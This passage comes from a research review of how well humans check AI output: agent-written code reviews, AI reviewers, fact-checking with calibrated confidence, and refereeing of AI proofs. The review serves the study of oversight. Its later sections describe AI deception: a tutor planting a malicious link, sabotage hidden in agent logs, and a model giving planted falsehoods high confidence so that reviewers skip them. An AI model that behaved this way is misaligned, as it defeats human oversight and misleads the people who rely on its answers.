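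A rising approval rate could reflect habituation, in which reviewers who keep seeing acceptable code stop looking closely, or it could reflect justified trust. Suppose 60% of an agent's pull requests are sound, and a reviewer approves all of those and half of the faulty ones. The reviewer then approves 80% of all pull requests, and faulty approvals make up 20% of the total. The approval rate could rise to 90% for either reason. If the agent improves so that 80% of its pull requests are sound, and the reviewer is as strict as before, faulty approvals fall to 10% of the total. If the agent is no better and the reviewer now approves three quarters of its faulty pull requests, faulty approvals rise to 30%.

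Yu and colleagues tried several ways to tell the two explanations apart. Approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date, which is evidence against the agents steadily improving. The pull requests did not get smaller, so they probably did not become easier to review. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. The researchers argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the agents' code as thoroughly as before.

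This last argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers would also leave fewer comments if the code got better. The comparison with human code has a similar weakness, since approvals of AI code would rise if the agents improved. The comparison between experience and date is more useful, but the two are hard to separate because each person's reviews accumulate over time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly measure the quality of the agents' code and can't rule out that the reviewers' trust was justified.

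Comments have become rarer on other code too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The number of human comments per thousand lines has roughly halved since early 2024, both for pull requests with traces of AI use and for those without. Some pull requests without traces probably contain AI code, but reviewers may also have less time for each change.

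Other GitHub data point the opposite way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, teams merged more than half of agents' pull requests without human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. Reviewers could be checking more of the agents' pull requests but checking each one less closely. Some of the paper's results also reversed depending on whether the researchers counted the programmer who had set the agent to work as an independent reviewer.

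### Twice as much code and less human review

Companies can also compare how much people review with how often the code goes wrong. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that, in June 2025, set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests with the help of AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, the researchers estimate that AI use raised a developer's output to about one and a half times what it would otherwise have been.

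The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. Reverts should have risen if the missing human reviews had been catching many serious defects, unless the AI reviewers caught those defects instead. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the company's developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

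But reverts reflect only the defects that someone notices and considers bad enough to undo the whole change, and they miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Programmers fix many defects with a further change instead, and the number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general. He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixes were for old defects or for new ones that AI had introduced. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

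When reviewers at this company got to AI code, they did examine it. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The main change was in how many pull requests people reviewed with any care.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

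By 2024, an AI reviewer could already find bugs that people missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then spent about 50 minutes looking for problems in each piece of code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the AI's criticism to the human's in 63% of cases.

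CriticGPT also reported many bugs that didn't exist. When contractors edited its criticism, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This way, people improved on a stronger AI, mostly by deleting its mistakes and seldom by adding problems it had overlooked.

Programmers also have trouble with those omissions in an ordinary review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 experienced developers to review small programs in which the researchers had hidden problems such as duplicated code and faulty logic. Some reviews started from scratch and others from a review by GPT-4, which had found 42% of the hidden problems on average. Developers found a median of 50% either way. With GPT-4's help they reported more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they reported did not increase, and they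 saved no time.

If the developers had searched as thoroughly as they did alone and then added GPT-4's findings, they could have reached about 71%, assuming that they and GPT-4 missed problems independently. The real figure would be lower because the same problems are easy for both, but the developers should still have gained something. Instead, they concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on and found hardly anything else.

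In a third arrangement, the developers received a review that they believed an AI had written. It listed every hidden problem, and they kept nearly all of it. Tufano and colleagues suggest that companies show the AI's review only after the developer has submitted their own. The safety net in the German screening programme worked in much the same way.

AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 1,000 real bugs from popular open-source projects. The projects' reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the team merged the change, and the other half were found only afterwards. The AI sees the code as it was at the time and lists its comments in order of importance. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, described 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, compared with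 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier.

The human reviewers scored 50% on this benchmark only because the researchers took equal numbers of bugs from before and after merging, so their score can't be fairly compared with the agent's. The agent found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and 79.6% of those they had caught. Of the 1,000 bugs, the agent missed 281, and people had caught 102 of those, or 36%. Together, the agent and the human reviewers would have found 82.1% of the bugs.

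These reviewers worked without seeing the agent's comments, so the 36% measures what people can add when they review code independently. Developers who read the AI's review first would probably add less, judging from the experiment with GPT-4. The agents were comparatively better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems, and people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

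Yang and colleagues also built 800 tasks from the private code of one large company, where the agents' scores fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowing how the wider system worked or running the code. A programmer who has worked on a system for years has clues that the AI lacks, and keeping a person involved is better in that situation, according to the model by Amin and colleagues. But Yang and colleagues did not compare the agents with the company's own reviewers on the same bugs, and nobody knows how many of those bugs such a programmer would find.

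The benchmark measures only how many known bugs an agent finds. The best agent wrote about six comments on each change, and the researchers did not check whether the comments that didn't match a known bug described real problems or false alarms. A team whose AI reviewer raises five false alarms for every bug would need people to separate the real bugs from the false alarms, as the contractors did with CriticGPT.

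AI reviewers can also be too trusting. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described it as working as intended. This matters for pull requests from coding agents, which often write the description as well as the code. The benchmark doesn't show how well AI reviewers handle such pull requests, because its changes date from 2015 to 2026 and many are older than coding agents. An AI reviewer may be worse at finding the mistakes of a coding agent built on the same model, if both misread the task in the same way.

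## Hard questions on which the AI beats its human checkers

A programmer can test code by running it, but someone checking an answer about organic chemistry or the plot of a long story has to know the answer, work it out or look it up. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 hard questions from nine existing sources to find out how much people could still add to an AI's answers. Some required graduate-level science or facts that take several searches to find. Others were about a long text or asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation.

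OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered every question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Several people also answered each question without seeing the AI's answer, and the researchers counted the majority's answer as the human one. The 420 participants were fact checkers from an online pool of paid AI raters, not specialists in the subjects. They could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely only on the AI tools.

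The researchers dropped one source of questions because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to tune their methods and the other 952 to test them. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and people answered 49.9% correctly. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, which is four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini alone. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

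### Why the combination gained so little

The combined systems kept the AI's answer unless its confidence was low. Some versions also required the people to be confident before switching to their answer.

People were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so always trusting the right one would have given about 78% accuracy. GPT-5-mini was right and people were wrong on about 28% of the questions. When only one side was right, it was therefore the AI about three times out of four. A rule for switching to the human answer has to identify the remaining quarter of these cases, and the AI's confidence could not be used to do that.

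On most of the sources, the AI was less confident when it was wrong, but people also did poorly on those questions. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it scored 37.7% and the majority vote of unaided people scored 35.2%. On the three sources about suspicious AI behaviour, where people could help more, the AI was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

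Selective automation therefore needs calibrated confidence that is also higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and people who do better than the AI where its confidence is low. A model that is right 69% of the time and gives every answer 69% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

### Two answers to choose from, or a question in pieces

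Xu and colleagues then tested two kinds of help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

Nearly all of the reliable gain came from questions that the AI had got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% with help. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. So with help, people caught about a quarter of the AI's errors but gave a wrong answer in 39% of the cases where the AI was right. Rejecting that many right answers did little harm only because the AI was usually wrong on these questions. If an AI were right 90% of the time and people checked it with the same two rates, their final answers would be right only 57% of the time.

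The researchers describe this as over-reliance. When the AI's main answer was wrong, people took one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and those who did were right less often than those who refused (22.0% against 28.9%). But the help didn't push people below their unaided accuracy, whereas the missing marks in mammography did. The second suggestion was sometimes correct and may have protected them a little, though people tended to settle on the first and discount the second.

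In the other kind of help, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and answered them. It gave a person the parts where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and then combined the answers. This worked best on questions that chain several facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born. People looked up the links that the AI was unsure of, and the combined answers were right on 11 of 20 such questions, compared with nine for unaided people and six for the AI alone. Accuracy on long stories also rose, from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the AI answered almost all the parts itself and scored 62.5% alone.

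When the question was split into parts, all 17 answers about suspicious behaviour were wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none of them were about whether the tutor had a hidden aim. On graduate-level science, splitting lowered the score from six out of 12 to one. Those problems required people to consider several constraints at once, and sometimes the AI was confidently wrong about every part and passed none of them on to people.

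### Questions that people got right and the AI got wrong

In conversations with a hidden agenda, people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the user towards giving away a researcher's email address. The AI was better at noticing technical threats, such as a dangerous link disguised as a learning resource. In records of AI agents at work, people recognised everyday kinds of fraud, while the AI found sabotage hidden in routine operations, such as a payment of the wrong amount. The 12 factual questions that only the people got right each needed a single search.

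A hospital or company could in principle use such patterns to decide who checks what. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a larger follow-up with 3,957 questions and 416 raters. They had an AI choose between the human answer and the model's based on the content of the question. This kept more of the people's correct answers than a method based on the model's consistency, but it also discarded more of the model's correct ones.

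The researchers had chosen tasks that were hard for AI, so people and Anthropic's Sonnet model were almost equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with a model. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than the better of the two alone.

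Help also made people's mistakes more like the AI's. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong, people answered 36.7% correctly unaided, but only 20.6% when they could choose from three answers suggested by Sonnet. On detailed plans for an AI agent that were in fact unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The researchers had shuffled the suggestions and hidden the model's confidence to discourage people from just taking its top-ranked answer. Even so, on one test of deception, when the top-ranked answer was wrong and the right answer was also on the list, people chose the right answer only 11% of the time.

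These comparisons are less controlled than a randomised trial. In addition, Sonnet could search the web when it answered some of the factual questions itself but not when it made suggestions, so people sometimes received worse advice than the answers it was scored on.

The follow-up still gives a reason to keep people involved. Sonnet's errors overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini than with people's, so always choosing the better of the two AIs' answers would have reached only 74.9% accuracy.

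### Showing the evidence and withholding the verdict

Google DeepMind researchers had already found a setting in which ordinary raters improved on a more accurate AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. Developers use such ratings to train and test models. If raters approve errors that look right, training can make a model's errors more convincing.

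An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority answer from human raters was right on 80.6%. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, they used the human answer instead. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain is slightly overstated because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, but combining the AI and human answers also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

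In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were no better than the AI when it was unsure. Here they were almost 11 points better, so it made sense to give them those cases.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping people judge the sentences on which the AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised individual accuracy from 71% to 86% where the AI was right, but lowered it where the AI was wrong. Showing only the search results and the quotations the AI had selected raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). With this evidence, the raters' majority verdict was correct on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, and the combined system reached 91.3%.

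Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because the researchers collected the ratings with evidence later and let people from earlier rounds return. In a final round, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% at the start. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made people less accurate. A company that tests a form of help only once, on new reviewers, could therefore keep using it after it starts to make them less accurate.

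### What specialists can add

Xu and colleagues caution that experts might do better than their raters, especially on science. One of their sources, GPQA, consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the right field got 65% correct, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%.

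When researchers built the GPQA test in 2023, the best AI scored 39%, but models passed the experts within about a year, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). If a specialist's errors were independent of the AI's, the specialist would correctly answer about two thirds of the questions that the AI got wrong. An outsider would correctly answer about a third, hardly more than by guessing. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a specialist who corrected those errors would still lower its accuracy by also changing more than about 7% of its right answers to wrong ones. For an outsider, the limit is less than 4%. These figures are optimistic, because questions that mislead the AI probably mislead specialists more often than other questions do.

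In the study by Xu and colleagues, the majority vote of lay participants scored 44.3% on a harder selection of GPQA questions, while GPT-5-mini scored 68.2%. The right answer was always the first option, which may have helped the participants, although the researchers doubt it mattered much.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied how expert quiz players work with AI. They ran tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. Sometimes the teams decided whether to delegate, letting an AI answer before they knew what it would say. At other times they saw the AI's answer first and decided whether to adopt it.

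In the delegation test, a moderator read clues aloud and any player, human or AI, could buzz in. A wrong answer could cost the team points and its chance at the question, so teams could mute an unreliable AI for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, but they made 73% of their muting decisions later than would have been best. Teams could judge an AI only by its record, and it had often lost them points by the time that record looked bad.

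Teams did very well when they could see the AIs' answers. They gave their own answer first, then saw two AIs' answers and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, those of a randomly chosen AI 59.4%, and their final answers 81.7%. A team that always knew which of the two AIs to trust would have scored 77.6%. Teams that started with the right answer kept it 98% of the time. It probably helped that quiz answers are easier to recognise than to recall, so a player who couldn't think of a name may still know that it fits the clues. The question writers had also targeted known weaknesses of AI, and the AIs used models from GPT-4.1's generation, so experts would have less to add to today's models.

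The AIs' confidence scores were almost useless for settling disagreements. Teams that relied on them were right 52.3% of the time. Agreement was a stronger signal, but it could also mislead. By the researchers' count, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, but that share rose to 64.5% when one of the AIs had made the same mistake as the team.

Disagreement between AIs can also show specialists where to look for errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about European heart guidelines and uses an AI judge to check each claim. Experts reviewed 100 claims that the judge had accepted, without knowing its opinion, and found five errors. Among claims that a second AI judge disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the others. If those rates hold, the disputed claims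 were about 4% of the total and contained about a third of the errors. This is a rough estimate from five errors, but it suggests that experts who read only the disputed claims would find errors efficiently and still miss most of them. The errors were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

### Mathematicians checking proofs written by AI

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the people who check the proofs often could not have written them. They can still check a proof by testing each step, but this can take a great deal of work. First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions are unpublished, began in early 2026 without formal grading. Its organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

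For the next round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, recruited 30 specialists to referee 39 proofs from four AI systems, with two or three referees per proof. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's proof passed. The referees often noticed that the AI had worked out the routine steps in meticulous detail but skimmed over the hardest ones. In some proofs, the AI claimed that a key step followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result.

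This pattern would mislead a referee who judges a proof by its general care. The best use of limited time is to go straight to the hardest step and look up the citations it depends on. But in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten experts who evaluated an AI's answers to scholarly questions set out to check the citations.

In the third round, in October 2026, five systems attempted ten problems each. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that 23 of the 50 attempts passed by the referees' average scores, and that the best system, ProofCouncil, passed on nine of its ten problems. Without referees, a mathematician would have had to guess which attempts were correct. But as the systems improve, referees will spend most of their time confirming correct work. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI that writes 100 papers a day, nearly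 all of them right, and a mathematician who reads all day and still misses the one subtle error. Radiologists have the same difficulty with rare cancers.

AI can take over some of the search for mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI proof-checking system that found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. In another case, OSVerify used an older model to find an error in a draft proof that several leading models had missed in twelve rounds of checks, much as the AI code reviewers had all approved the same faulty condition.

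Specialists also make mistakes in the answers they use to judge AI. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, found errors in 42% of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third before people went through them. Some of an AI's apparent errors on such tests may therefore be errors in the answer key.

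Unlike doctors and lawyers, mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and have a small program verify every step. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with such proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no confirmed substantive errors remaining in the main results, although people have not independently reconstructed every proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

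A person checking a formal proof has to read only the statement of the theorem, not the whole argument. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the original problem asks, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes. If it doesn't, the AI may have given a correct proof of the wrong theorem, and the program that checks the proof cannot detect the error.

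## Fact-checking with a weaker and a stronger AI

Few claims outside mathematics come with a proof that a computer can check, so people usually have to weigh what they can find out themselves against what an AI tells them. A reviewer who improves on one AI's answers may add nothing to a stronger AI's. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how well people judge statements at each level of AI confidence. In the latest version, from August 2026, they use those measurements to estimate what the same people would add to a much stronger AI. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the X-ray experiment.

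In July 2024, 1,501 Americans from an online panel each judged 30 statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia text. About 65% of the statements were true. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, then gave their own probability on a slider. Anything above 50% counted as answering "true". They earned 35 cents for each right answer and learned the truth after each statement.

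GPT-4o had no internet access. The researchers calibrated its probabilities before showing them to participants. They sorted almost 42,000 statements into 200 groups by GPT-4o's raw score, then replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. They told participants that the AI was calibrated.

### What people add at each level of confidence

Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true. Someone who always follows the AI will answer "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below. They are right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. Let V(x) be the chance that a person who sees x and can also look things up judges the statement correctly. Review helps when V(x) is higher than max(x, 1 − x).

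| AI's probability (x) | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people, V(x) | Effect of review per 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | 30 fewer right |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | 120 more right |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | 70 more right |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | 20 fewer right |

Of 1,000 statements with an x of 0.24, 240 are true and 760 are false. Following the AI means answering "false" every time and getting 760 right. People got about 730 right, or about 30 fewer. V(x) gives only this net loss, not the catch rate or the wrongful-override rate. For example, if people corrected half of the AI's 240 errors, they must also have wrongly overridden about 150 of its 760 right answers.

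People did worse than the AI when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and better in between. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out over all statements: people were right 73.5% of the time, and they would have been right 73.3% of the time had they followed the AI. Reporting only these averages would have hidden that review helped on some statements and hurt on others.

### Five ways to divide the work

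The researchers used the V(x) curve to predict how accurate different arrangements would be, then tested five of them on 2,000 new people in September 2024. Each person judged eight statements under each arrangement. The researchers had registered the arrangements and their cut-offs beforehand in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024).

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
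|---|---|---|---|
| People | Only that 65.4% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probabilities (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI if x is below 0.40 or above 0.67, otherwise people | Only that 57% of the remaining statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI if x is below 0.33 or above 0.69, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

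GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate than people working without its help, who were right 68.9% of the time. The last arrangement did best because it gives each statement to whichever side is more accurate at that x. It was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who saw the AI's probability and made every decision themselves.

Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. V(x) is almost flat in that range, so a person who learns that x is 0.45 rather than 0.6 does hardly any better. Radiologists in the X-ray experiment did worse when they saw uncertain predictions, but here such predictions did no harm and helped very little. Almost all the benefit came from selective automation, which also saved labour. People spent an average of 44.6 seconds per statement when they decided everything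 with the AI's help. Under the best arrangement, the average fell to about 20 seconds, counting the statements that the AI decided as taking no time.

A more complex way of combining people's judgments with the AI's would probably not have helped much. The researchers fitted a statistical model to combine people's stated probabilities with the AI's as accurately as possible, and it reached 75.3% accuracy.

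### Too much faith in their own evidence

People may give an AI's opinion too little weight because they distrust the AI or because they are too confident in their own findings. These participants were overconfident. Statements they rated as definitely false were true 29% of the time, and statements they rated as definitely true were false 16% of the time.

On the scale the researchers used for the radiologists, where 1 is the correct weight, participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6. Suppose the AI puts the odds at 3 to 1 that a statement is false, and a quick search finds evidence that doubles the odds that it is true. Weighing both correctly gives odds of 3 to 2 that the statement is false. With the participants' weights, the AI's 3 shrinks to about 2.4 (3^0.8) and the person's 2 grows to about 3 (2^1.6), so the person answers "true".

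According to the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would have made participants 1.7 points more accurate, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1 points. These estimates assume that everyone combined evidence in the same way, and the researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis. If these estimates are right, telling reviewers how accurate the AI is won't help much. Reviewers would need to learn how often they themselves are wrong, which may take a while, because these participants were still overconfident even though they saw the right answer after every statement.

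The radiologists had seemed to distrust the AI rather than overrate themselves. Agarwal and colleagues hypothesize that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. However, much of the radiologists' apparent distrust may have come from how they used the probability scale.

Confident predictions also made people work less. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when x was 0.5. Spending less time would make sense if they then followed the AI, but they still overruled it too often. The reduced effort did little harm by itself. The researchers estimate that when x was below 0.25, people's own evidence pointed to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often than it would have without the AI's prediction, and that there was hardly any difference at other values of x.

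A company might try to counter overconfidence by exaggerating the AI's confidence, for instance by displaying 100% whenever the actual figure is 75% or more. The researchers calculated that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people took the numbers at face value. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% they reached with unexaggerated numbers.

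### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol

If V(x) depends only on the people, researchers can estimate the value of review for a new AI without a new experiment, using only the AI's probabilities for a set of statements with known answers. Agarwal and colleagues did this for 5,000 of the statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, which could search the web.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
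|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of the work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

By the researchers' unrounded figures, the best division of statements between people and the AI beats the AI alone by 2.3 points with the weaker AI, but by only 0.4 points with Sol. Sol rarely gives a statement a probability close to 50%, and most of the statements that still go to people have an x near 0.33 or 0.69, where people are hardly better than the AI. Out of 1,000 statements, people would judge 139, which would add about four right answers and take an hour and three quarters at 45 seconds each.

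The estimate is much worse for people who review everything. They did slightly better than the AI alone with GPT-4o, but they would do 3.4 points worse than the AI alone with Sol.

Even the 0.4 points may be too high, because the answer key contains mistakes. The researchers checked 20 cases in which Sol disagreed with the key and found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12. If the same is true of Sol's other apparent errors, its real accuracy is closer to 95%, and people have fewer than half as many errors to catch. Twenty cases are too few to be sure.

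### Would people respond to a better AI in the same way?

The second stage was a good test of whether V(x) stays the same when people see different information from the same AI. For example, people who saw only one of three probabilities were 73% accurate at 0.24 and 78% accurate at 0.81, and the curve had predicted 73% and 79%. The curve was most clearly wrong for people who saw no AI predictions. They did 1.6 points better than expected, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also somewhat easier for people.

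Nobody has tested whether V(x) stays the same when the AI changes. Amin and colleagues point out that this approach typically fails when a person and an AI draw on the same evidence. GPT-4o had only its memory, while participants could search the web, so they often had different evidence, and their probabilities were only weakly correlated. Sol can run the same searches as the participants. If it has searched and still puts a statement at 50%, a person's search will often find nothing useful either, and the person is unlikely to be right as often as 62% of the time. Reviewers now also have their own AI tools, whereas in 2024 most people on the panel said they had never used such tools there. Both changes would make review less valuable than estimated.

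Practice could make human review more valuable. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study became much more accurate over several rounds of fact-checking, and V(x) would presumably rise for reviewers who improved like that. People might also learn to follow Sol when it is confident. That would reduce the harm they do when they make all the decisions, but it would not make them more useful on the statements Sol is uncertain about.

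Skilled reviewers would also add more accuracy. The researchers divided the first-stage participants by how well they did on the first half of their statements. With the best division of work for each group, the stronger group would have beaten GPT-4o alone by about 3.5 points, and the weaker group by about one. Professional fact-checkers, who were not in the experiment, might do better, but professional training doesn't prevent people from underusing an AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who saw accurate AI predictions chose the right treatment 81% of the time, while the AI was right 91% of the time.

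The statements were also politically neutral, and V(x) could be far lower on political topics. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which an AI identified 90% of the false political headlines, but its fact-checks did not make readers better at telling true headlines from false ones.

### When the AI's confidence is wrong

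The best arrangement sends people nothing that the AI rates above 0.69, so it depends on the AI's probabilities being accurate. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 statements a 95% chance of being true, but only 80% of them are. The company expects 50 errors and gets 200, and no one checks any of them. *AI Design Sufficient Statistics* (2025), an earlier draft, noted that calibrating the AI removed one way for people to help, which is correcting its overconfidence. The experiment may therefore understate how much people can add to an uncalibrated AI.

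How well Sol's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends on the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy when it had to tell AI-made portraits from real photographs. But Sol was only 8.5 points more confident when right than when wrong, so its confidence was a weak guide to which answers needed checking. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested Sol and five other models on questions about financial documents. Sol's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 78.9% when irrelevant files surrounded the ones it needed, and Sánchez concludes that the models are as confident when wrong as when right.

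A newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the company's previous generation, and five of the models did worse than a model would by guessing at random and saying so. A company that uses a model can correct its probabilities as Agarwal and colleagues did, but it needs cases that resemble its real ones and have known answers, and it has to repeat the work for each new model.

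Calibration offers little protection if someone has tampered with the AI, or if the AI itself learns to mislead its checkers, which Jain and colleagues consider possible in future systems. GPT-4o's errors in the experiment were ordinary mistakes. A deceptive system could rate chosen false statements 95% likely to be true, and no person would check them. Among 1,000 statements with that rating, a well-calibrated system would get about 50 wrong. Ten planted falsehoods would raise the total to about 60, a difference that a calibration check could easily miss.

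The company could have people check a random sample of the confident cases. If they checked 5% of those 1,000 statements, the sample would have a 40% chance of containing at least one of the ten falsehoods. If they recognised four in ten of the falsehoods they saw, the chance of catching any would be 18%. Reviewers should probably judge the sample without seeing the AI's answer. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, people were relatively often right where the AI was wrong when the task was to spot deception by an AI. On one of the two deception tests, people's accuracy fell by 6.2 points when they chose from answers an AI had suggested.

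## Explanations that make wrong answers harder to reject

In the fact-checking experiment, GPT-4o gave people a probability without an explanation. Chatbots usually explain their answers, and many researchers have hoped this would help people notice wrong ones.

An explanation can help people judge an AI's answer if it contains something easier to check than the answer itself. If an AI says that 8,051 is not a prime number, few people can judge that in their heads. But if it adds that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm it in seconds.

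Most explanations give the reader more to check. If an AI says that a politician died in Massachusetts and adds the date, the town and the cemetery, a reader who wants to be sure has three more facts to look up. The added detail may also make the answer more believable to someone who looks up nothing. Explanations like this make people agree with the AI more often whether or not it is right, as happened with the car buyers who saw the most of the AI's workings.

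### Highlighted words and short arguments

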